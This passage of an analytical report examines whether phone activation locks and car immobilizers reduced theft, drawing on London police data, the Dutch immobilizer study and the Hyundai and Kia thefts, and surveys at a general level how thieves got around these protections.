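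Measuring from 2013 also makes the result look stronger. Robberies reached a record high that year, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco, but not on BART* (2017), and crime often falls after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. The fall between 2015 and 2016 is harder to dismiss, because smartphone robberies fell by 22% while larceny in the city fell by 8% and property crime by 9%. Robberies that didn't involve phones would be a better comparison, since robbery involves force or threats and may follow a different trend from other thefts.

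On the BART rail system, however, thefts of phones and other electronics were holding level in 2017, according to its deputy police chief, who said thieves were grabbing devices as the train doors opened and running off. Passengers carried the same kinds of phones as people on the street, and the same law applied. Either those thieves could still make money from locked phones or they hoped to find unlocked ones.

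Comparing California with other states would not isolate the law's effect either, because makers put the locks on phones sold throughout the country. A better test would compare theft rates for Android models made just before and just after the deadline, since many Android phones had no built-in lock before 2015. That would require knowing how many of each model people owned and how many had the lock turned on. Gascón's totals for 2015 and 2016 combine all brands and both old and new phones, so they cannot show whether the law added anything to what Apple had already done.

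## How did the trade in stolen phones survive the locks?

Thieves kept stealing phones because buyers abroad could get many of them working again and sell the rest for parts. London is the best documented case. Its police recorded about 64,000 stolen smartphones in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024, according to testimony to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The count fell to 71,867 in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it was 39,793, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

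The rise to 80,000 is hard to reconcile with the theory behind activation locks. About 80% of the stolen phones were Apple's, and Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, told the MPs that 91% of its UK users had the lock turned on. In the earlier illustration, locks on nine phones in ten cut the average return from a theft by about four-fifths. Yet criminal gangs in London were paying £300 to £400 for a stolen phone that cost perhaps £1,000 to £1,300 new. Either the gangs could open many of the locked phones, or the parts were worth much more than the illustration assumed.

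### Where the phones went

Around mid-2024 the police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of some 4,000 stolen phones and asked whether and where they had come back online. Darren Scates, the force's chief technology officer, told MPs that about 75% had moved abroad, with about 28% in Algeria and another 28% in China or Hong Kong. His colleague James Conway said that about 75% of the exported phones were back in use. If these are separate figures, 56% of the sample was back in use abroad. But Apple and Google could trace only phones that went online, so the two men may have been describing the same figure. The BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* gives a later police estimate that 78% of stolen phones connected to overseas networks.

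One smuggling network may have handled a large part of this trade. In December 2024 a box of about a thousand iPhones bound for Hong Kong, almost all of them stolen, was found at a warehouse near Heathrow. The Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK’s largest phone theft crackdown* estimates that the network sent up to 40,000 phones to China in a year, paid thieves up to £300 each and sold some phones for as much as $5,000. London phones can sell for more in China than local ones because they lack the restrictions Chinese authorities impose, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*, a Sky News report from June 2026. The same report says police had seen Snapchat adverts offering children up to £380 for an iPhone, with a £100 bonus for stealing ten.

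### Ways around the locks

Exporting a stolen phone gets it beyond the blacklist. Scates said only about 10% of the world's network operators take part in the shared blacklist, and that coverage is poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. But an activation lock works in every country, so exporters also need a way to unlock the phone, or a buyer for its parts.

Changing a phone's serial number, or IMEI, also gets around blacklisting. Farrell cites a 2008 estimate that 5% to 8% of phones in use in Britain had altered IMEIs, although altering them had been illegal there since 2002. The new number usually belongs to a legitimate phone, so networks can catch the copies by looking for duplicates, as Vodafone did in Ireland. Davis said that Apple's activation servers also check for phones disguised as something else.

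Some thieves avoid the lock by taking a phone while its owner is using it, or after watching the owner type the passcode. Until recently, a thief with the passcode could change the account's password and turn off the lock. A thief who gets into the phone may also be able to reach the owner's money. Conway described a gang with links to Algeria, convicted in November 2024, that smuggled phones and took an estimated £5.1 million from their owners' bank and cryptocurrency accounts.

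Other criminals persuade the owner to lift the lock. Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) mentions fake messages that ask for account details and aggressive ones that tell owners to remove the phone from their account. Sellers in Shenzhen, the Chinese electronics hub, often try to blackmail owners, according to heise online's *House of stolen iPhones*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. Apple's servers will accept an unlock request from the real owner, however well Apple protects them.

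While a stolen phone is wrapped in foil or kept in a signal-blocking bag, its owner can't track it or order it to lock. In September 2026 police officers waded into a London pond to retrieve six foil-wrapped phones that a suspect had thrown away. Any fail-open switch has this weakness, because the device keeps working unless an order reaches it. Google has added a feature that locks the screen without an order if a phone goes offline in suspicious circumstances. A bag also doesn't help a thief get past the server check that follows a factory reset.

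Finally, some locks had bugs. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer whose team builds theft protection, told MPs there was evidence that people were reusing stolen Android phones despite the lock. Google strengthened the lock in Android 15. For the next version, it looked for ways to block a phone even after someone had bypassed the lock.

### Whole phones or parts?

The police and the phone makers disagreed about what buyers did with the phones. The police thought most were resold whole, so they wanted Apple and Google to refuse service to stolen phones. Davis warned that concentrating on this would miss the market for parts. According to Apple, a phone's parts can be worth more in total than the whole phone. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained in October 2025 that the makers had insisted on the parts explanation "without any evidence to support this assertion".

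The trace of 4,000 phones is the best evidence that stolen phones are resold whole, but some of the phones in the 75% may have ended up as parts. Scates described phones that had "popped up on the internet", which could include locked phones that contacted Apple's servers during a failed setup, unless Apple and Google excluded them. Dion Price, chief executive of the phone-locking company Trustonic, estimated that only 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide go for parts. He gave no method, and his company sells locks for whole phones. But 6abc's report from Shenzhen, *Stolen iPhones being tracked to black market in China*, quotes a man who has worked there as saying of stolen iPhones that "you can really only sell for scrap parts these days".

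Both accounts could be right about different phones. The Financial Times found that unlocked phones were worth the most, but that even remotely locked ones had a "market price", according to PhoneArena's *So where do stolen iPhones go*. A sensible dealer would unlock the phones that can be unlocked and strip the others for parts. If so, as locks improve, dealers will strip more phones and unlock fewer, and the makers' account will become more accurate.

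### When theft pays

A simple break-even rule shows how much the two markets matter. It treats the thief and the exporter as one business. Theft pays while

q × W + (1 − q) × P > C,

where q is the share of stolen phones that get unlocked, W is the value of a working phone, P is the value of a locked phone's parts, and C is the cost of stealing a phone and getting it to the buyer. The trade breaks even when q = (C − P) / (W − P).

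Suppose a working phone sells abroad for £800, somewhat less than it costs new in London, and shipping and unlocking cost £50 per phone. These figures and the two values for parts in the table are assumptions. Only the £350 in the first row comes from the police. It is the midpoint of their range of street prices.

| Payment to the thief | Total cost (C) | Break-even q if parts are worth £150 | Break-even q if parts are worth £50 |
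|---|---|---|---|
| £350 | £400 | 38% | 47% |
| £200 | £250 | 15% | 27% |
| £100 | £150 | 0% | 13% |

Exporters who have to pay £350 for each phone lose money if they can unlock fewer than 38% of them. But they would probably then offer thieves less. If thieves will still accept £100, parts worth £150 cover the exporter's whole cost, and the trade can survive even if nobody can unlock the phones. In that case, reducing the value of parts matters as much as improving the lock.

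London's thieves might well accept less, because they run little risk. In the year before the Sky News report, police identified and dealt with a suspect in 6.9% of personal robberies and 0.9% of thefts from the person. More arrests would raise C, since thieves would want more money for the added risk. The rule leaves out fraud against the owner, which makes an open phone more valuable. It also assumes that lower profits mean fewer thefts. Katarina Zotovic, a digital-forensics analyst at the consultancy S-RM, told MPs that organized gangs might instead steal more phones to make up the lost income. She concluded that a solution may need to eliminate a stolen phone's value, not just lower it.

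### The makers' answers before 2026

Apple extended its activation lock to parts in October 2024. When someone repairs an iPhone with a supported part from a locked phone, the customer now gets a warning. Some parts still work in the second phone, but the repairer can't pair them with that phone, so some features work less well. This lowers P in the break-even rule, but not to zero, because a customer who wants a cheap screen may not mind the warning.

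Stolen Device Protection, which Apple introduced in early 2024, is meant to stop thieves who know the passcode. Away from familiar places such as home or work, the phone requires the owner's face or fingerprint before it reveals stored passwords. To change the account password or turn off Find My, the holder must pass that check, wait an hour and pass it again. The delay gives the owner time to report the phone lost. By June 2025, over 55% of eligible UK devices had the feature turned on.

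Davis gave MPs a reason for not turning it on for everyone. His wife had dropped her iPhone on a pebble, which disabled the face-recognition camera, and she had to go home to unlock the phone. Wingrove similarly argued that Google's offline lock suits a city with good reception better than a rural area where phones often lose their signal. MPs were unconvinced, and one pointed out that drivers don't have to opt in to their car's immobilizer or understand how it works.

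### The dispute over cloud blocking

Since October 2023 the Metropolitan Police had been asking Apple and Google to go further and refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI was on the stolen list. This would extend the blacklist to countries whose networks ignore it. Unlike an activation lock, it would also work if the owner had given the password to a criminal. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had written a lost-and-stolen system for the mobile network Orange, told the companies to "just do it".

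The companies' main objection was abuse. Davis said that more than a thousand people a month impersonate Apple customers to get at their data or delete their accounts, and he feared that some would report other people's phones stolen. The police had already raised this concern with Vodafone, which said it saw no significant abuse of network blacklisting and could unblock a phone after a mistake. That is reassuring, though a worldwide block might attract more blackmailers than one that works mainly in Britain. Wingrove also argued that IMEIs belong to the networks' systems, whereas Google identifies its customers by their accounts. Blocking would therefore take coordination, but that hardly makes it impossible.

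Several MPs suspected a commercial motive. Replacing London's stolen phones cost about £50 million in 2024, and Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, suggested that Apple would lose sales if the thefts stopped. Davis denied that Apple benefits from its customers' distress. Farrell had described the same incentive ten years earlier, noting that each theft can produce a new sale, while the maker would have to pay for prevention.

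Cloud blocking would also have limits, since a changed IMEI might evade it and it would not affect the trade in parts. Zotovic thought it would help as a second layer but would not make a dramatic difference. Price wanted a national register of every phone entering the country, so that a theft report could trigger a hardware lock even if the owner had done nothing beforehand. He said Trustonic's customers already use such a system in 35 countries. By his account, when one company in a market adopts it, thieves turn to its competitors within six to nine months, and total thefts fall only after the rest of the market adopts it too.

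By the end of June 2025 Apple was considering "how IMEI-blocking could be enacted". Nine months later the head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, gave the industry until June 2026 to make stolen phones unusable anywhere in the world. If it missed the deadline, he would ask the government to legislate, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*.

### What Apple changed in 2026

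In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced an agreement with Apple that they said "is making stolen phones unusable". According to the announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, Apple and the police now routinely share the identifiers of stolen phones and track whether the phones reappear. Apple had also made "a global change to its security system", which the announcement doesn't describe. Neither the police nor Apple said that Apple had begun cloud blocking.

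The only specific change in the coverage is to Stolen Device Protection, which Sky News reported Apple had recently turned on by default. The change came with iOS 26.4, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026), and had reached ordinary users by April. "Default" may be too strong a word, though. *iOS 26.4* (2026), a software developer's blog post about the February test version, describes a screen with a large "Turn On" button above a small "Not Now", so users who saw it could still decline, much as California's law allows.

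Rowley said that a few months earlier most stolen phones were being reactivated because of security flaws, and that now only a minority were, but he gave no percentages. Even if he is right, the trade could still be profitable. With the assumptions above and parts worth £150, a fall in q from 75% to 40% cuts the average value of a stolen phone from about £638 to £410. After spending £50 on shipping and unlocking, an exporter could still pay the thief £360.

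The new default is also unlikely to have produced this improvement alone. In August 2025, Apple described thieves who learn the passcode as a "much more rare threat" than ordinary phone theft, and more than half of eligible UK devices already had the protection by then (Apple, 2025). Perhaps passcode theft was more common than Apple believed, or the unspecified global change accounted for more of the improvement. The latest sample may also have made the improvement look bigger than it was, because criminals had had less time to export and reactivate those phones.

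In October 2026 the police reported that thieves were increasingly posing as trusted organizations to get passwords from victims, and sometimes threatening them. This change in tactics suggests that phones had become harder to open. An hour's delay and a face scan offer little protection if the owner uses another device to remove the lock.

### How much of the fall was policing?

Thefts began to fall well before Apple's new default, so the default cannot explain the start of the decline. Conway reported a drop of about 15% in thefts in the first months of the financial year that began in April 2025, and phone thefts and robberies fell by 12% over 2025 as a whole. Earlier security measures might have contributed, including the lock on parts and users' voluntary adoption of Stolen Device Protection.

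The geography points more strongly to policing. From January to May 2026 London had 6,700 fewer phone thefts and robberies than in the same months of 2025, a fall of 20.6%. Westminster, where the police had concentrated their efforts, accounted for 4,500 of that reduction. Its thefts fell by 46%, which implies a fall of only about 10% in the rest of the city. Better phone security should reduce thefts everywhere, not mainly in one borough. If some thieves moved from Westminster to other areas, the 10% understates the effect of whatever else was reducing theft across London.

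In Westminster, the mayor's funding doubled the number of officers in the West End, and police used drones and fast electric bikes to chase thieves. They also tried to identify suspects heading into known hotspots before any theft, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts phone theft by 10,000 offences following year-long crackdown*. Vehicle crime in London also fell, by 13.9% in the financial year 2025/26, and phone locks had nothing to do with that.

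The police totals imply that thefts from June to August 2026 were about 16% lower than a year earlier, a smaller drop than in January to May. The fall should have accelerated over the summer if the 2026 changes had made stolen phones close to worthless. This does not rule out a later effect, because thieves and buyers may need time to notice that phones have lost value. The "four-year low" that the police announced in October refers only to August, when there were 3,963 offences, the fewest for any August since 2022, when there were 3,311.

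On this evidence, policing probably explains most of the fall up to the spring of 2026. Phone security probably made a smaller contribution, which may be growing. Reactivation rates by phone model and month of theft would help separate the two effects. So would theft figures from Paris or Madrid, where phones received the same software but the Metropolitan Police does not operate. Rowley has asked the government to require phone companies to publish data on stolen phones and reconnections.

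## Did car immobilizers reduce theft, and how were they beaten?

Immobilizers reduced car theft, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that phone locks reduced phone theft. Studies found that cars with an immobilizer had theft rates roughly 40% to 80% lower than comparable cars without one. Joyriders mostly gave up on these cars. Professional thieves stole the keys instead, and after about ten years they learned to defeat the electronics.

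### How a car recognizes its key

An electronic immobilizer typically disables at least two of the circuits an engine needs, such as the ignition and fuel pump circuits. A transponder, a small chip in the key, sends a weak radio signal to a receiver near the ignition lock, according to *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology. If the signal carries the correct code, the immobilizer turns the circuits back on.

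In the simplest designs the code never changes, so anyone who records it can copy the key. Better designs use a challenge and a response. The maker stores the same secret number in the key and the car. When the driver turns the key, the car sends it a random number, and the key scrambles that number with the secret and sends back the result. The car does the same calculation and checks that the answers match. The random number is different each time, so a recording of one exchange is useless for the next.

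An immobilizer doesn't need a network, because the key and the car each hold a copy of the secret. It therefore works in an underground garage, in a shipping container or in a country where the maker has no business. But the maker usually can't fix a weak design remotely, so it has to bring in the cars and perhaps replace the keys too.

The driver doesn't have to do anything either, except take the key out. This matters because it can be hard to persuade drivers to secure their cars. The Australian paper describes an experiment in Plymouth, England, in which researchers checked the doors, windows and trunks of 1,000 parked cars before a publicity campaign about car crime and another 1,000 afterward. Drivers had left 19% of the cars insecure before the campaign and 19.2% after it.

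### Who required immobilizers

In 1992 Britain's Home Secretary tried to embarrass carmakers by threatening to name those whose cars were stolen most, and the government then published theft risks by make and model. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring immobilizers, which applied to all new passenger cars from October 1998. Australia followed in July 2001 and Canada in 2007. Western Australia went further than the rest of Australia and from 1999 required immobilizers in used cars when they changed hands. For the first two years it paid $50 toward each installation.

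The United States never required immobilizers. A 1984 law told carmakers to stamp identifying numbers on the parts of models that thieves often stole, but exempted models with an anti-theft device that regulators thought would work as well as marking the parts. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, argues that this exemption gave General Motors (GM) a reason to start fitting immobilizers in 1986. Immobilizers still spread more slowly than in Europe. By 2010, about a third of cars on US roads had one, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands, according to van Ours and Vollaard (2013) in *The Engine Immobilizer*.

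### The Dutch study

The effect of an immobilizer is hard to measure by comparing new cars with old ones, because theft risk changes as a car ages and newer cars also tend to have better door locks. Comparing national theft totals before and after a mandate is no better, since governments tend to act when theft is unusually high, so theft might have fallen anyway.

Van Ours and Vollaard used the European mandate to get around these problems. It forced makers to add immobilizers within a few years, whatever the theft risk of a particular model, and different models got them in different years between 1995 and 1998. The Dutch vehicle registry supplied records of every stolen car from 1995 to 2008. The study follows 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series, and calculates a theft rate for each combination of model, age and calendar year, which gives 3,597 observations. It then estimates

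ln(theft rate) = β × I + effects of calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture,

where I is the share of those cars with a standard immobilizer. The other terms remove anything that affected all cars in one year, all cars of one age, and so on. What remains in β is the difference that the immobilizer made.

Because the equation uses logarithms, an estimate of β corresponds to a percentage change of e^β − 1. The table gives both.

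| Group of cars | Estimate (logs) | Change in theft rate |
|---|---|---|
| With an immobilizer, ignoring displacement | −0.72 | −51% |
| With an immobilizer, allowing for displacement | −0.46 | −37% |
| Without one, after newer cars of the same model had it | +0.26 | +30% |
| City cars with an immobilizer | −0.68 | −49% |
| Economy cars with an immobilizer | −0.75 | −53% |
| Compact cars with an immobilizer | −0.34 | −29% |
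| Mid-size cars with an immobilizer | −0.31 | −27% |
| Executive cars with an immobilizer | −0.16 | −15% |

The first row overstates the benefit because some thieves turned to older cars. The second row compares protected and unprotected cars before that shift, so it is a better guide to a fleet in which nearly every car has the device. However, the estimate of the shift is imprecise and barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

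The working paper's estimate of a 46% net reduction, or "some 50 percent", comes from reading the logarithms directly as percentages. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, reports a reduction of 40%, much closer to the figure converted from the logarithms.

Preventing a theft with immobilizers cost less than the estimated harm from a theft. About 0.5% of Dutch cars were stolen each year before the mandate, and a car lasted about 14.5 years, so its lifetime risk of theft was roughly 7%. A 40% reduction lowers that risk by 2.9 percentage points, or one prevented theft for every 34 cars. Each immobilizer cost no more than €50, so preventing one theft cost at most about €1,700. Estimates of the total harm from a car theft ranged from €5,000 to €12,000.

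Immobilizers reduced theft most for small cars costing around €10,000, which attract people who want a joyride or a lift home after a night out. For executive cars, at around €50,000, the study could not rule out that the immobilizer had no effect. Thieves who sell expensive cars make enough from each one to justify spending time getting the key or hauling the car away on a truck.

The main threat to the result is that carmakers may have improved other security features at the same time. Van Ours and Vollaard reply that central locking and alarms spread much more gradually, and that they get nearly the same estimate when they include only cars built closer to the changeover. Some owners of older cars had added their own immobilizers, which would make the estimate too low.

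### A larger effect in the United States?

With GM's first immobilizer, the PASS-key, the car checked a coded capsule in the key against a microchip. Farrell compares the GM models that got the PASS-key with similar models from other makers, such as the Chevrolet Camaro with the Ford Mustang. The data cover 141,385 thefts of new cars between 1983 and 1995.

From 1983 to 1988, thieves took an average of 9.5 of every 1,000 new cars in the GM group, and from 1992 to 1995 they took 2.1. The comparison group's rate barely changed, going from 4.5 to 4.3, so thefts of the GM models fell by 77% relative to that group. The GM models ended up at half the comparison group's rate, which is hard to explain by the tendency of unusually high theft rates to drift back toward the average. There is no sign that thieves switched to the comparison models, although thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose for a while.

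Farrell also concludes that immobilizers caused the whole 80% decline in US vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020, and that they probably explain the entire decline in other rich countries. This is much harder to show. An earlier US study found that the theft rate fell by 49% between 1990 and 2007, while the number of cars without immobilizers fell by only 19%. If 19% of cars had immobilizers, and these prevented 80% of thefts of those cars, they could explain the whole fall only if those cars would otherwise have accounted for 61% of all thefts.

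Farrell answers that GM protected the riskiest cars first. It did, but the ten models with the highest theft rates in 1985 accounted for only 24% of new-car thefts, so many other models would have to be involved. The 19% may be too low, though. Automotive Fleet reports that by model year 2000, immobilizers were standard on 62% of models from makers other than Hyundai and Kia.

The Dutch figures raise the same difficulty. Farrell quotes an 85% fall in Dutch car theft by 2008. If putting immobilizers in every car cuts theft by 40%, thefts should have fallen to 60% of their old level, rather than 15%. Farrell considers the 40% a serious underestimate, partly because the study left out sports and luxury cars and because one in five vehicles already had an immobilizer by 1995. But the working paper gives roughly that share for new cars in 1994, and new cars are a small part of the fleet. Better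 policing, other security features or changes in young people's habits may well have contributed to the decline.

### Displacement to older cars

Australian and British researchers also found that some thieves moved to older cars, though not enough to cancel the benefit. After Australia's mandate, thefts of cars under three years old fell faster than average, while some thieves shifted to cars six to nine years old. Thefts of cars aged 10 to 13 also fell, which an immobilizer rule for new cars cannot explain. Farrell credits a national program to add immobilizers to older cars, but stricter rules on reusing the identity numbers of written-off cars may also have helped.

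The quality of the device mattered. In 2000, Australian thieves took 29 of every 10,000 cars whose immobilizer met the national standard, 48 of every 10,000 with no immobilizer, and 53 of every 10,000 with other immobilizers, so a substandard device was apparently no better than none. In 2006 the standard device was still associated with a 37% lower theft rate, compared with 39% in 2000. These comparisons are weaker than the Dutch one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programs, notes that the first Australian study did not address cases where thefts had started falling before the immobilizers arrived.

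In England and Wales, thieves turned to older cars in the first few years, but theft of these fell too as unprotected cars disappeared. Farrell also notes that attempted thefts started to fall later than completed ones, as one would expect if thieves tried the new cars, failed for a while and then gave up. A 2015 Home Office paper attributed about half of the decline to immobilizers, because theft peaked in 1992, when the device was thought to be still new. Farrell and a colleague replied that carmakers had been putting it in high-risk models since 1988.

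Displacement can also shift the risk of theft from owners of new cars with immobilizers to owners of old, cheap cars, who are less likely to have theft insurance and so less able to bear the loss. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* notes a British suggestion to offer cheaper mechanical devices for older cars in high-crime areas.

### Why protection spreads slowly

A rule that covers only new cars doesn't reach the whole fleet until the old ones wear out. If a car lasts 14.5 years, about 7% of the fleet is replaced each year. The table assumes that no car had an immobilizer before the mandate, that thieves find all cars equally attractive, and that they don't switch to older cars.

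| Years after the mandate | Cars with an immobilizer | Fall in thefts if it prevents 40% | Fall in thefts if it prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 55% |
| 15 | 100% | 40% | 80% |

This rule fits Australia fairly well, where 71% of vehicles had an adequate immobilizer ten years after the mandate. It is too optimistic about the final years of replacing the fleet, because some cars last much longer than average. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly every car takes about 25 years. Total thefts also fall more slowly while many old cars remain, because some thieves switch to them.

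Governments can speed this up by covering existing cars, as Western Australia did, and makers can protect the riskiest models first, as GM did. Delivering a lock as a software update, as Apple did in 2013, avoids most of the wait. Few 1990s cars could have received such an update, and even those would have needed new keys.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Hyundai and Kia provided an unplanned test of what happens without immobilizers. Only 26% of their 2015 US models had one as standard, compared with 96% of other makers' models. The companies included anti-theft devices in the same models in Canada and Europe, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins States Calling for Recall*.

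For years this made little difference. Until 2020, insurance claims for theft of recent Hyundais and Kias were close to the national average. Then young people posted videos showing how easily they could start the cars without a key. The insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that theft claims for the two makes in 2021 were over 30 times their 2019 level in Wisconsin and over 10 times in Colorado. In the Twin Cities, thieves took 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

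In the second half of 2023, Hyundai and Kia vehicles had 11.7 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (a vehicle year is one car insured for a year). This was more than 11 times their rate in early 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other brands, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). A general rise in crime cannot explain the gap between brands. But cars without immobilizers were already on the road before thefts surged, so the wave also required an easy theft method and a large audience for it.

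In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering free software that stops the car from starting unless a key is in the ignition. It works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and many people use the switch on the door instead. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared cars with and without the update in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for model, location, the driver's age and other differences. Theft claims were 46% lower for updated cars, and claims for theft of the whole car were 52% lower. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, probably because thieves broke a window or the steering column before finding that the car wouldn't start.

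Owners chose whether to get the update, so part of the difference may reflect more careful owners. The update also cannot directly explain most of the fall in theft claims for the vulnerable cars, which was about 70% between mid-2023 and December 2024. The institute found the update on about 40% of eligible cars, which implies a direct reduction of about 18%. Hyundai's own figure for coverage was 68%, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025), but that would still imply a reduction of only 31%. Claims also fell for cars without the update. Thieves may have stopped trying because they couldn't tell which cars had it, or stealing these cars may have become less popular.

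Car theft was also falling generally. Carrier Management reported that Hyundai and Kia's share of US vehicle thefts dropped from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2025, when thieves took 659,880 vehicles. These figures imply that thefts of the two makes fell by about 57% and thefts of all other makes by about 30%. The Governor of California's *Vehicle theft in California dropped nearly 25% in 2025* (2026) credits police operations for the fall there and doesn't mention the software. The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model nationally in 2025.

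### How thieves got around immobilizers

An earlier device, an ignition lock that also blocked the steering, had become standard in the United States by 1969, and theft fell by about a third during the 1970s. But by the mid-1980s thieves had learned to force these locks too, and by one estimate a single technique accounted for perhaps 80% of all vehicle thefts.

Thieves first got around immobilizers by stealing keys from showrooms, jackets in restaurants, changing rooms and houses. An immobilizer can't prevent this because it checks the key, not the person using it. But stealing a key takes longer and is riskier than forcing an ignition lock, and van Ours and Vollaard found that only a minority of thieves seem to have switched to it. Carjacking stayed very rare in the Netherlands.

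Some immobilizers also used **weak ciphers**. A cipher is the method the key uses to scramble the car's random number. In 2005, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories broke the cipher in a Texas Instruments chip found in many Ford keys. Its secret was only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities. A computer that tries a billion a second would get through them in 18 minutes. With a 96-bit secret, the same computer would need about 2.5 trillion years, unless the cipher has a flaw that allows a shortcut.

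Several makers, including Volkswagen, used a chip called Megamos Crypto with a 96-bit secret and an unpublished cipher. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and Radboud University worked out the cipher from key-programming software sold online, and found such shortcuts. They told the chip's maker in late 2012, about nine months before they planned to publish. In June 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block the paper. The judge recognized the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The researchers published in August 2015, with one sentence removed.

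Volkswagen's worry was reasonable because it could not quickly replace the keys and chips in cars already on the road. The Hyundai and Kia videos later showed how much damage publicity can do when a weakness is easy to exploit and slow to fix. But the injunction left the flaw in place, and because anyone could already buy the software from which the researchers had extracted the cipher, it kept the details from owners and insurers more effectively than from professional thieves.

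Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker will learn how a cipher works, so they design it to stay secure as long as the key is secret. They publish the design and invite others to break it before anyone relies on it. A maker that does this finds flaws while they are still cheap to fix, and doesn't have to choose later between silence and a recall. Outside researchers have continued to test immobilizers after sale. Ferapontov (2020), in *Will an immobilizer save your car from being stolen?*, reports on one such study presented at a hackers' conference, and considers immobilizers as vulnerable as other complex technology.

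**Relayed signals** defeat cars that open and start while the key stays in the driver's pocket. These cars are designed on the assumption that a key within radio range is close by. Two thieves with radio equipment can relay the signals between the car and a key inside the house. Because the real key produces the correct responses, even a perfect cipher doesn't help. In 2011, researchers at ETH Zurich made this attack work on all ten models they tested, from eight makers. Some makers have since added keys that switch off when they are not moving. Others measure how long the key's reply takes, because a relayed signal has farther to travel.

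Thieves can **misuse repair tools** to program a car to accept a new key. Garages and locksmiths need these tools to replace keys that drivers have lost. Dutch police described thieves reprogramming cars this way about ten years after the immobilizer was introduced. Carmakers could restrict the tools to their own dealers, but independent garages would lose business and drivers would pay more for a spare key.

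**Attacks on internal wiring** do not require the key. A modern car's computers exchange messages over shared wires, and many accept them without checking their source. In 2022 thieves in London stole a security researcher's Toyota after damaging it around a headlight. He and a colleague traced the theft to a device that connects to the wiring there and sends a false message that the key is valid. Carmakers can prevent this by having the computers authenticate each other's messages, but that is difficult to add to older cars.

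| Defense | In use from | What weakened it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and ignition locks (US) | 1969 | Forcing the lock | About ten years |
| GM's first PASS-key | 1986 | Weaknesses in the design | Under ten years; GM was replacing it by 1994 |
| Immobilizers to the EU standard | 1995–1998 | Reprogramming the car | About ten years |
| Keys that work from a pocket | Around 2000 | Relayed signals | About ten years until the public test of 2011 |
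| Hyundai and Kia's software | 2023 | Drivers not setting it; alleged bypasses | Partial from the start |

These periods are approximate. Each one ends when a workable attack became known, which may be well before most thieves could use it. Van Ours and Vollaard found no clear loss of protection in the first ten years of cars with immobilizers. Occasional thieves lack the equipment and skill for the later attacks, so an immobilizer that a professional can beat may still stop most would-be thieves.

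### Organized export and the response up to 2026

Export makes expensive attacks worthwhile. A €5,000 device for starting a certain model would cost far too much for a joyrider, but a gang that used it on 50 cars would pay only €100 per car, and could ship them to countries where nobody checks whether they are stolen. A review that Farrell cites found that immobilizers usually reduced temporary thefts more than thefts in which the owner never got the car back. Export seems to be a smaller part of the problem in California, where police recovered 84% of stolen vehicles in 2025.

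Carmakers have mostly responded by replacing the design. GM followed the PASS-key with an improved version, then a supposedly tamper-proof system that thieves also beat, and then transponder keys. British insurers' standards went through six generations of immobilizer between 1993 and 2014. The Australian paper recommends that regulators specify how long a device must resist attack but leave the design to manufacturers, so that a method that defeats one car doesn't work on every other.

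Lawmakers have targeted both theft devices and carmakers' security practices. Canada, where gangs were shipping stolen cars through the port of Montreal, created new offenses in 2024 for possessing or distributing devices for car theft. Britain's government introduced a bill with a similar ban in February 2025. Since July 2024 the European Union has required makers of new cars to have an approved process for managing the risk of cyberattacks, including after the cars are sold.

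The US federal safety regulator refused in 2023 to order a recall of the Hyundais and Kias because its standards do not require immobilizers, according to NOLN's *NHTSA Won’t Recall Theft-Prone Kias and Hyundais* (2023). The states then used consumer law. In December 2025, 35 attorneys general announced a settlement under which the two companies will put immobilizers in all their future US cars. The companies will also offer owners a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition lock, even on cars that already have the software, which the states said thieves often bypassed. The companies estimate that the sleeves could cost more than $500 million. Owners have a year from the date of their notice to get one. As with the software, the number of protected cars will depend on how many owners make an appointment.

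## What happens when someone else can switch off a product you hold?

Phone owners can lift their own activation locks, and car owners have the keys to their immobilizers, so honest owners have little reason to resist either one. But if a maker, lender or government controls the switch, it may well be used against the lawful owner. Remote disablement has made stolen goods useless, but it has also stranded drivers who had done nothing wrong. People who distrust such a switch can disconnect the product, modify it, buy from someone else or go to court.

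### Stolen harvesters and televisions

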